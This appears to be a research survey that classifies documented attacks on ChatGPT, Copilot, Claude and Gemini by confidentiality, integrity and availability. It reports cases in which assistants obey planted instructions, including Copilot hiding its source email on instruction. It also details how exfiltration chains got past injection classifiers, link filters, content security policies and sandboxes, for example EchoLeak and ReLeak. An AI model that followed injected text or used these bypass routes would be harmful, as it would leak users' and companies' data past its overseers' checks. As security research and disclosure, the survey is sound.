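# Documented attacks on OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google language model products, classified by confidentiality, integrity and availability

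## What counts as a documented exploit, and the three properties

A hosted language model product is a chatbot or assistant that a company runs on its own servers and customers use through a website, an app or another program. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2022, security researchers, and sometimes the vendors themselves, have published working attacks on these products. Some attacks pass a user's private messages to a stranger. Others plant false statements in an answer or stop the assistant from answering.

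Computer security has long described such harms in terms of three properties a system should preserve, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Writers on AI security have adopted these terms, and on a strong reading, some of them claim that every documented attack on the four vendors' products breaks exactly one of the three. This claim matters in practice because a security team that sorts its risks under three headings will also check its protections under those headings, and will overlook whatever they leave out.

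### The parts of a hosted product

The language model in the product computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The rest of the product is ordinary software, which assembles the model's input, called the context, before the model runs. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is not normally visible to users. The user's message and the earlier conversation follow. If the product has persistent memory, the software adds the assistant's saved notes about the user. If the product can search, the software also adds retrieved documents such as web pages, files or emails.

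The model's output may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a program that sends email. If it is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. An interface then displays the final answer. If the answer contains an image address, a browser will fetch the image from whatever server the address names. An attacker who gets private data written into such an address has an exfiltration channel, a route by which stolen data leaves the system.

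Vendors intend some of this text to carry more authority than the rest. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a systematic study of prompt injection, condenses several vendors' documents into a ranking in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's. Web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority, and the model should treat them as material to work on. To support this ranking, the software tags each passage with its source, and the vendor trains the model to heed the tags.

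But the tags are only more text in the same stream. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database engine can receive a query and its data separately, so that nothing a visitor types into a form will run as a command. A language model has no such separation, he explains, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". On this view, developers may never fix the vulnerability completely and would do better to limit what a misled model can do.

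*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides experimental support for this. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different source tags and trained simple classifiers to tell, from a model's internal activity, which tag enclosed the text. Because only the tag varied, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then put an entire conversation, including the model's private reasoning, inside user tags. The classifiers still rated the reasoning passages, on average, 85% likely to be the model's own reasoning and only 2% likely to be user text, because the style of the passages affected the model's internal activity more than the tags did.

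Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) send out secret data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but a further test comes closer to showing a cause. When Ye and colleagues reworded forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, the success rate of their attack fell from 61% to 10%.

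### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model follows as if it were an instruction from the user or developer. The security company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. That September the engineer Riley Goodside published examples, and Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In Goodside's first example, the prompt was an instruction to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the first one and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

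In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the prompt into the product. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the product, and instead places the text in material that the model reads, such as an email, web page or file. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden words telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tried it on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in web pages that it could read from the browser. Prompts that Bing Chat's filters caught when a user typed them got through when they were in a web page.

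Someone who types an injection into an application is usually attacking the company that runs it, for example to read its system prompt. An indirect injection makes the assistant act against its own user, who may only have asked for a summary. Researchers call an attack zero-click when it needs no action from the user beyond such ordinary use. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

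Two kinds of attack are easily confused with prompt injection. One is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, which a user can write without overriding anyone else's instructions. In the other, which is harder to name, an attack succeeds without the agent obeying a malicious instruction. In August 2026 Anthropic published a commissioned test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in which none of 720 indirect injections succeeded against its current models with automatic screening of actions switched on. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the same setup that, by his account, works about 80% of the time. The agent unpacks a downloaded archive, then runs a harmless-looking program that loads a file planted in the archive. A reader objected that the agent had obeyed no malicious instruction, and Willison,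 in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, agreed, calling it "more of a confused environment attack". A classification that covers only prompt injections will therefore miss some successful attacks on assistants.

### The three properties

The three properties are much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), written when many people had begun to share one machine, lists three kinds of violation, which it credits to earlier specialists. In unauthorised release, a person reads and takes advantage of information without permission. In unauthorised modification, a person changes stored information, perhaps without seeing it. In unauthorised denial of use, an intruder keeps a legitimate user from reading or changing information, for example by crashing the system or firing a bullet into the computer.

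In that paper, an act is "unauthorised" if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which fits a paying customer who extracts a chatbot's system prompt. They also count unauthorised use of a proprietary program as a kind of release. The copying of commercial models raises the same problem.

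American law has since defined the three properties in the U.S. Code's *§ 3542. Definitions*. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". NIST, the US standards agency, based its rules for federal computer systems on this wording. Its *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually cited as FIPS 199, defines a loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as disruption of access or use.

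NIST has agencies give each type of information three separate ratings, based on the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. A law enforcement body might rate its investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. A power plant's sensor readings need no secrecy but rate high for both integrity and availability. The 2004 standard uses the triad to assess every system on all three properties, and nothing in it supports assigning each attack to just one.

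The definitions also need some stretching to fit an assistant. Saltzer and Schroeder had stored information in mind, whereas an assistant writes new text on demand and acts through tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly extends integrity to the correctness of the model's behaviour, its outputs, the requests it sends to tools and its persistent memories. A more cautious extension keeps the old idea of authority at the centre:

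- Confidentiality: information reaches only those authorised to have it.
- Integrity: information and actions are not changed by those without authority to change them.
- Availability: authorised users get the service when they need it.

Authority matters most for integrity, because language models make mistakes even without an attacker. A wrong summary is a quality defect if the model erred on its own, but a loss of integrity if the sender of an email caused the error. If the user asked for a slanted summary and got one, none of the three properties has been compromised.

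### One email, three attacks

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions in white text on a white background, which the worker cannot see. The software adds them to the model's context with the rest of the email, and the model follows them.

If the passage tells the assistant to send the contents of the inbox to an outside address, confidentiality is lost, even if the summary is perfect. If it tells the assistant to report a false change in a supplier's bank details, integrity is lost, because the worker reads a falsehood from the stranger, although nothing leaves the inbox. If it tells the assistant to reply that it cannot summarise today's mail, availability is lost for at least that one answer, although the messages remain private and accurate.

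The technique stayed the same while the attacker's request changed, and the request determined which property was violated. People can easily overlook this when they speak of "prompt injection" as one attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, a thesis from October 2026, observes that some threats affect several security categories at once, and gives prompt injection as its example because it can lead to leaked data, violated integrity and malicious content. This is true of the technique, but a single attack does not necessarily break two properties, since the leaked data and the violated integrity may come from different attacks.

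In the inbox version, the user never asked the assistant to send that email, so a stranger has changed the assistant's actions as well as obtained its data. An analyst may count this as one loss or two, depending on whether they label an attack by the first property broken, by the final harm or by every property broken.

Researchers produced real attacks similar to the invented email early on. Greshake and colleagues used planted text to make Bing Chat coax a user into giving their real name and then try to pass it on through a link. They also made it produce wrong summaries, which they labelled an integrity attack, and described corrupting an assistant's searches so it could not give a useful answer.

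### Rehberger's paper

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), published in December 2024, is the fullest attempt to match real attacks to the three properties. It collects exploits that Rehberger had mostly found personally and had already described on the blog Embrace the Red. The paper covers only prompt injection, in sixteen scenarios: eight for confidentiality, five for integrity and three for availability.

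| Rehberger's heading | Scenario | Products or software named |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Revealing the system prompt | Bing Chat; a training game by the company Lakera |
| Confidentiality | Data leaving through image addresses | Eleven products, among them ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat and Google Bard |
| Confidentiality | Data leaving through automatic link previews | Chat software such as Slack, Discord and Teams |
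| Confidentiality | Data leaving through links that the user clicks | Microsoft 365 Copilot; Amazon Q for Business |
| Confidentiality | A tool sending out a user's email | ChatGPT with the Zapier plugin |
| Confidentiality | A tool making private code repositories public | ChatGPT with the Chat with Code plugin |
| Confidentiality | Spying instructions stored in persistent memory | ChatGPT |
| Confidentiality | Takeover of a computer that the model operates | Claude Computer Use |
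| Integrity | A scam message in place of a summary | Google Docs |
| Integrity | A link that connects the victim to the attacker by video call | Gemini in Google Drive |
| Integrity | Instructions that take effect only for a chosen reader | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Integrity | Invisible characters in text and links | Microsoft Copilot |
| Integrity | Control codes that interfere with a terminal | Command-line tools built on language models |
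| Availability | Tool calls that trigger one another in a loop | ChatGPT |
| Availability | Refusal to summarise an email | Microsoft Copilot; Apple Intelligence |
| Availability | Lasting refusal through persistent memory | ChatGPT |

Eight, five and three are counts of scenarios, or kinds of attack, and should not be read as frequencies. The image scenario alone covers eleven products, ten of them from the four vendors. The paper also covers only what one researcher looked for, in one family of attacks, up to one date. Several entries concern other companies' software. The loop scenario records a defence that worked, since ChatGPT stopped after ten calls because OpenAI had foreseen the problem. The tally is a first indication that prompt injection researchers have written much more about theft than about denial of service. Rehberger likewise writes that availability is "discussed less frequently".

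Some attacks fit more than one heading. Invisible characters appear under integrity, but they can also cause a loss of confidentiality when they carry data out inside a link, as they did in the Copilot exploit listed under clickable links. The takeover of a computer through Claude appears under confidentiality, although an attacker who can run programs on someone's machine can do much more than read what is on it.

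None of this damages the paper's modest thesis that prompt injection "can compromise all aspects of the CIA triad". One sound example under each heading is enough to establish that, and the paper provides them. Rehberger does not say that the collection is complete or that each exploit belongs under only one heading, and mentions in passing that some specialists think the triad itself is incomplete.

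### The stronger claim

ToxSec, a security engineer writing under that name, later made a bolder claim in *Threat modeling LLM apps with the CIA triad and OWASP Top 10*, an undated article that cites events of November 2025. It states that every documented production exploit on the four vendors' models "maps onto one of those three". As evidence, ToxSec cites Rehberger's paper, describing it as a 40-page catalogue, though it is a fraction of that length. The paper covers a selection of one researcher's findings up to December 2024, so it cannot show that the claim holds for everything other people found, or for anything found afterwards.

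"Maps onto one" is also ambiguous, and the claim that each attack breaks exactly one property really joins two claims:

1. Coverage: every attack fits at least one of the three properties.
2. Exclusivity: no attack fits more than one.

ToxSec may intend only the first claim. An attack that harms someone without breaking any of the three properties would refute only coverage, and an attack that breaks two would refute only exclusivity.

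Coverage and exclusivity also conflict, because a definition of integrity that helps one weakens the other. The 2026 survey defines integrity to include the model's behaviour in general. Every successful prompt injection changes that behaviour, so every one counts as a loss of integrity and the whole family is covered. But an injection that steals data then breaks both integrity and confidentiality, which violates exclusivity. Under the 1975 definition, integrity protects only stored information. Thefts then fall under confidentiality alone, which makes exclusivity much easier to satisfy, but the falsified summary fits under no heading because nobody altered a stored record.

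ToxSec's article has this problem but doesn't mention it. It puts the model's output, including its decisions to use tools, under integrity, and says that prompt injection breaks integrity. It then lists the theft of chat histories by indirect prompt injection under confidentiality, though by its own definitions the theft belongs under both. The article treats a service as available if it can take the next request without running up the operator's bill. Copilot's refusal to summarise one email would hardly count as a loss of availability by that definition, but Rehberger classifies it as one.

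Other classification schemes add headings. The 2026 survey adds five to the original three: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, and control over what a model may do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* uses six aspects and files prompt injection under "governance and control", outside the triad. The extra headings show that specialists who sorted these threats found three headings too restrictive, but they do not by themselves prove that the triad leaves threats out, since an agent that exceeds its user's wishes may have lost integrity too. Whether the specialists were right depends on the individual cases.

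### Which attacks count

A documented production exploit is an attack shown to work on a live commercial product and described in a public report, paper or vendor notice. Here, the product must belong to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic or Google, or be a service connected to one of theirs, such as a plugin. The account must come from the discoverer or the vendor, because second-hand lists repeat errors, such as a wrong page count for Rehberger's paper.

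The requirement of a live product excludes much valuable research. Greshake and colleagues' tests on Bing Chat qualify. In the same paper, they made an injected email copy itself to contacts in a user's address book, but that experiment does not qualify because it used a mock email program they had built and supplied with prepared messages. The agent experiments of Ye and colleagues are also excluded because they ran in a test setup. Such work is still evidence about how attacks work. The attack must also be on the product itself. A criminal who uses a chatbot to break into somebody else's network has misused the chatbot but usually has not broken into it.

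Most documented exploits are proofs of concept, meaning demonstrations by researchers with no known victim. Exploitation in the wild, meaning use against real targets by people other than researchers, needs separate evidence. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, makes a similar distinction. According to CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, a flaw is at the "Proof-of-Concept" stage when code for exploiting it is public and nobody has reported an attempt to use it. It moves to "Attacked" once someone reports an attempt, successful or not, or once ready-made tools for the attack exist, so a flaw can reach this stage without any victims.

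Rehberger's sixteen scenarios are demonstrations, and the paper names no victims. Attackers are now clearly attempting injections in practice. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses, and a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. But a planted instruction harms nobody until an assistant reads it and follows it. Damianakis and Psounis also analysed entries from two public competitions, where only about 2% of the distinct attempts achieved what the attacker wanted.

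## Confidentiality of users' data

An attacker can use a planted instruction to steal a user's data only if the assistant reads text that the attacker wrote, can access private data, and has an exfiltration channel. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same security problem in any system that has all three.

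The attack on the office worker's inbox would fail if any one condition were missing. If the assistant skipped mail from strangers, it would never read the hidden text. If it could open only the email containing that text, it would have nothing worth stealing. If it could neither send messages nor display links and images, it might still gather the worker's secrets, but it would show them only to the worker.

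The first two conditions are hard to remove because customers pay for them. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is useful because it reads incoming mail and searches the rest of a company's files. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's write-up of a 2026 conference talk, concludes that the channel is the only one of the three conditions that a vendor can realistically control. These attacks have therefore largely followed a pattern in which vendors close one channel and researchers find another.

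An attack can expose private data without sending it to the attacker's server, as in one of the older cases that Rehberger collected. Instructions on a web page caused ChatGPT's Chat with Code plugin to make the user's private GitHub repositories public, so anyone could read the code. OpenAI removed the plugin. In the Zapier case, where the plugin could send out a user's email, the fix was milder and required the user to confirm before anything was sent.

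The three conditions describe an outsider stealing a user's data, and they don't cover every loss of confidentiality. For example, a customer who gets a chatbot to print its system prompt doesn't need a separate channel to extract it, because it appears in the chatbot's answer.

### Image addresses and links, 2023 to 2024

Chat assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the interface turns into headings, links and pictures. A picture's address can include extra text after the server's name, so an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model insert a picture whose address ends with a summary of the conversation. When the browser requests the picture, it sends the summary to the attacker's server, which logs the request. The picture does not need to exist, and the user sees at most a broken image.

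Rehberger and another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, each described this attack in 2023. Rehberger found it in eleven products: five from Google (Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab), three from Microsoft (Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat), ChatGPT, Claude and the chat service Discord. The five separate findings at Google suggest that a fix in one product did not carry over to the next, though these counts do not rank the companies by carelessness.

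According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the flaw, followed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic fixed Claude in 2023. OpenAI added a check on whether an image address was safe to load, but in December 2023 Rehberger found that ChatGPT's mobile apps did not apply it, and the macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024 lacked it too. Rehberger later used this gap in SpAIware, an attack through ChatGPT's persistent memory. Such a check protects users only if every program that displays the answers applies it, including the new ones that companies keep releasing.

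Links are a weaker channel than images because someone has to click them, but removing them from an assistant would annoy its users, which helps the attacker. In February 2024 Rehberger reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a phishing email. Instructions in the email made Copilot search the user's inbox and write what it found into a link, using Unicode characters that models can produce but screens don't display. The user saw an ordinary link and a request to click it. Inspecting the visible text would have revealed nothing wrong, so the usual advice to look before clicking is less useful against this attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon responded to a similar problem in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer making links clickable.

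### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) worked without the click. Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account on which Willison was commenting, describes the attack step by step. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds a timeline and an analysis of the defences.

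When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's email, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. Only employees can question Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search may pick up that email. Aim Labs made this more likely by sending one long email with sections on ordinary office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeating its instructions to the model in each section. A question about any of these subjects could then bring the instructions into the context.

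Microsoft had trained a classifier to recognise prompt injections and block them before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples, since injections can vary so much in topic, tone and language. More examples might not be enough, though, because ordinary office emails often ask people to look something up and pass it on. A classifier strict enough to block every such request would also block much legitimate mail.

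The next safeguard removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers before the user could click them, which should have kept the model from giving the user a link containing secrets. The filter recognised the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed another form, in which the address appears elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. Aim Labs could now steal data, but only if the user clicked the link.

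Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, and the same gap in the filter let both through. If the answer contained an image, the browser would request its address automatically. A third barrier, the content security policy of Copilot's web page, initially blocked the attack. This policy lists the servers from which the browser may load images, and it included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server.

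Such a policy protects data only if the permitted servers don't forward requests elsewhere. Aim Labs looked for a permitted service that would fetch an outside address on request. A service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, did this, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did it without any action by the victim. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

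Willison describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which would send the browser on to the attacker's server. Ravia says the Microsoft service made the request on the browser's behalf, without redirecting the browser. The difference matters for the defence because a browser can enforce a policy only on its own requests, not on those made by a server in Microsoft's data centre.

Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have led a suspicious user to the email. However, the email contained an instruction to its recipient never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction. Anything in the context could leak this way, including the chat history and anything the search had retrieved from the company's files.

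Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application, but whether it was depends on what counts as ordinary use. The image attacks of 2023 needed no click on a link either. According to Ravia, though, earlier attacks either relied on the user to point the assistant at a hostile page or file, or could take only limited data. EchoLeak was a real advance because Copilot fetched the hostile email without the user pointing to it. Reddy and Gujral go further and write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches. That understates two years of exploits on live products, and EchoLeak has no confirmed breach either, since Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Willison's description of EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products seems more accurate.

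According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft afterwards made Copilot strip footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and reportedly gave companies options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some settings. The second change addresses the first of the three conditions, but a Copilot that ignores outside mail will miss information its user wanted.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

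In the same summer, researchers found comparable thefts at OpenAI and Google. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT function that works through many sources and writes a report, when a user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and let it browse the web. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) explains that the attacker sent an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white type, which the agent read while going through the inbox.

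ShadowLeak used a new channel, sending data directly from OpenAI's servers, where the agent was running. EchoLeak had needed the victim's browser to request an image. An image filter or a content security policy in the user's browser therefore could not have stopped ShadowLeak, and an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

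GeminiJack exposed corporate data through Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies, and the related product Vertex AI Search. Noma Security found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker planted instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. The instructions took effect when an employee ran a routine search, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

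GeminiJack then sent the stolen text out inside an image URL. "Google didn't filter HTML output," Noma's Sasi Levi told TechNadu, adding that the team had extracted long emails but had not found out how much text would fit. Google has since patched the flaw. It had already dealt with this use of image URLs in Bard two years earlier, but the weakness returned in a newer product whose assistant could access far more data.

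### Copilot after EchoLeak

Data could still be stolen from Copilot after Microsoft's repairs. Embrace The Red reports that in autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Copilot could now display a small web page inside the chat. Microsoft had removed ordinary image tags from these previews, but Rehberger found, partly by asking Copilot for ideas, that the page's style sheet could still request a background picture or a font from an outside server. The list of permitted servers was looser for fonts than for images, and both lists depended on which Microsoft site Copilot was running on.

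Nothing loaded until the user switched to the preview, so Rehberger used the planted text to request that Copilot open the preview, and Copilot did. In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there". Copilot searched the mailbox, found an email about a code and put the email's contents into the address of a font. Rehberger reported the font channel in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on March 5, 2026. The version of Copilot built into the Edge browser could open a web page whose address contained the user's data, so Rehberger needed no font or image there.

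Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on June 15, 2026, describes a data theft from Copilot Enterprise Search that required one click. A link to the search page could include a question in its web address, and Copilot immediately carried out this text as an instruction. An attacker could therefore send a link that made Copilot search the victim's email and put the result in an image address. Phishing filters were unlikely to block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site.

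Two further weaknesses allowed the data to leave. Microsoft's software converted any web code in an answer into harmless plain text, but only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already processed the image tag and sent its request. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so Varonis sent it to Bing, which the policy permitted. To search by image, Bing's servers then fetched the attacker's address to inspect the supposed picture, as Teams had done in EchoLeak a year earlier.

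Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and changed its servers in early June, before the disclosure, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*. Varonis does not say which of the weaknesses Microsoft repaired. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of active exploitation.

Bing came up again later that year. On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click thefts from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the renamed Aim Labs, which had reported all three to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20. As in EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim never had to open, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports. They differed in how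 the data got out:

- Images: Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- Files: Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with data, and Microsoft's background processing of the file sent the data out. Microsoft fixed this on November 11.
- Code: Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers broke the isolation and sent the data out directly. Microsoft fixed this on September 17.

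Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), reports that in the tests, data left through the file channel between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. A user would not have seen the leak by reading Copilot's answer. The code channel contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves these sandboxes. Other agents built with Microsoft's tools can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

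Antipov adds that AI agents, directed by the researchers, drew up test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. Rehberger did something similar on a smaller scale when he used Copilot against itself. If searching for channels becomes easier, a vendor can find them before attackers do, but an attacker needs to find only one.

Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks when it published. As far as anyone has reported, all of these cases are proofs of concept. Microsoft's denial is stronger evidence than Cato's, because data stolen through EchoLeak would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, where Microsoft could have looked for it, while Cato knows only what it has heard. Victims also have little reason to report a theft that looks like a broken image.

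| Case | Vendor | Entry point | Channel | User action needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image flaw, 2023–24 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Text in material the assistant reads | Image address | Giving the assistant the material | Separate fixes for each product; Claude in 2023; OpenAI's first fix missed its mobile apps |
| Copilot link attack, 2024 | Microsoft | Phishing email | Link containing invisible characters | Clicking the link | July 2024 |
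| EchoLeak | Microsoft | Email | Image address, by way of Teams | Asking Copilot a question | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers; footnote-style links and images reportedly stripped from outside content |
| ShadowLeak | OpenAI | Email in a connected Gmail account | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Asking for research that covers the inbox | Early August 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Google | Shared document, invitation or email | Image address | Running a routine search | Patched after the June 2025 report |
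| Font attack | Microsoft | Shared document | Font address in a page preview | Typing anything to Copilot | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | Link to a Microsoft page | Image address, by way of Bing | One click | Early June 2026, on Microsoft's servers |
| ReLeak: images | Microsoft | Email | Image address, by way of Bing | Asking Copilot a question | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak: files | Microsoft | Email | Link inside a generated file | Asking Copilot a question | November 11, 2026 |
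| ReLeak: code | Microsoft | Email | Network request from the code sandbox | Asking Copilot a question | September 17, 2026 |

Seven of the ten rows cover only Microsoft products. This may be partly because Copilot can access a whole company's mail and files, which attracts researchers, and because one team returned to it after its first success. The table is not evidence that Copilot is less safe than its rivals.

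OpenAI and Google have tried a more general way to limit the channels through which data can leak. According to Embrace The Red, their assistants automatically load a URL only if the company's search index already lists it as public. A URL that the model has just composed from someone's email will not be in the index. An attacker with many indexed pages could still extract a little information through which page the assistant loads, but the check makes large thefts much harder. Rehberger did not think that Microsoft's Copilots had a similar defence.

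### The flaw and the harm

These attacks count as losses of confidentiality because each let an outsider read data that only the user or the employer was entitled to read. That classification may not describe what was wrong with the products, though.

The discoverers themselves use other terms for this. Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection and proposes a narrower term, "LLM Scope Violation", for cases in which untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. This is compared to an older kind of security hole, in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to fetch things for it. Willison sees no need for the new term and attributes the problem to an underlying flaw, the model's inability to take account of where its tokens came from. Neither diagnosis mentions secrecy as such. Ravia even calls the attack a complete compromise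 of Copilot's "data integrity", although it did not alter the stored data.

Reddy and Gujral break EchoLeak into six steps and match each to the list of common weaknesses in language model applications published by OWASP, a nonprofit. Disclosure of sensitive information appears at only two steps, the image and the Teams proxy. The others come under headings such as prompt injection, excessive agency and insecure handling of output. According to ThaiCERT, Microsoft makes a similar distinction between weakness and disclosure, describing SearchLeak as a command injection vulnerability that could let an attacker disclose information.

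The email that got past Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak could instead have planted a falsehood, as in the example of the office worker's inbox, and the attacker would then have needed no channel for getting data out. So the weakness that let the email in is not specific to confidentiality. The Teams proxy, however, is clearly a confidentiality flaw, because all it did in EchoLeak was carry information past a barrier that Microsoft had put there to keep information in. The broken sandbox in ReLeak is another.

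SearchLeak does not quite fit Willison's diagnosis. The attacker's text arrived in the place meant for the user's question, so even a model that tracked the source of every token perfectly would have attributed it to the user. The fault was in ordinary software, which gave the attacker's text the user's authority.

The number of CVEs assigned to an attack can differ from the number of flaws it used. EchoLeak chained several weaknesses but has one CVE number. ReLeak used one way in and three ways to get data out, and it has three numbers, presumably because Microsoft could close each way out separately. Closing all three would still leave the way in open.

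"Confidentiality" describes the harm EchoLeak causes, but it describes the flaw only at the point where the data gets out. A security team that classifies EchoLeak only under confidentiality will rightly check its image filters and permitted servers. It has less reason to ask why a stranger's email could direct a search of the company's files, which was still possible when Cato tried it again in the summer of 2026.

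## Confidentiality of models, training data and traffic

The thefts from Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini took users' documents and email, and nearly all of them began with planted instructions. A hosted product also holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and private reasoning, which the vendor wants to keep secret, and a system prompt, which the developer may want to keep secret. The training data may contain personal details of people who have never used the product, and users' conversations cross networks that third parties run. Many attacks on this information need no prompt injection, because the attacker is a customer asking permitted questions or an eavesdropper who never sends the model anything.

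### System prompts

Rehberger's catalogue of exploits includes a case in which Bing Chat revealed its system prompt. Leaks of this kind are usually direct prompt injections.

It is debatable whether a system prompt, which the model has to read before every answer, was ever a secret. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 definition it was, because the developer controls the text and did not want it released. The definition in American law is harder to satisfy, because it requires preserving "authorized restrictions" on access, and a system prompt has hardly any. Its only protection is that the model is trained not to repeat it, which a persistent user can often overcome.

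The Bing Chat leak still counts as a slight loss of confidentiality, though it would not if Microsoft had chosen to publish the system prompt. Developers would do better to assume that users will eventually read the prompt, and to keep passwords and other people's data out of it.

### Training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much of it an outsider could extract. Their usual method was to give a model a few random words from the web and let it continue. This worked well on models that simply continue text, but ChatGPT replied as an assistant, and only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from known web text.

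The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word, often a few hundred times, and then began producing other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from the training data. OpenAI does not publish its training set, so the researchers combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte reference set. They counted output as training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in this set.

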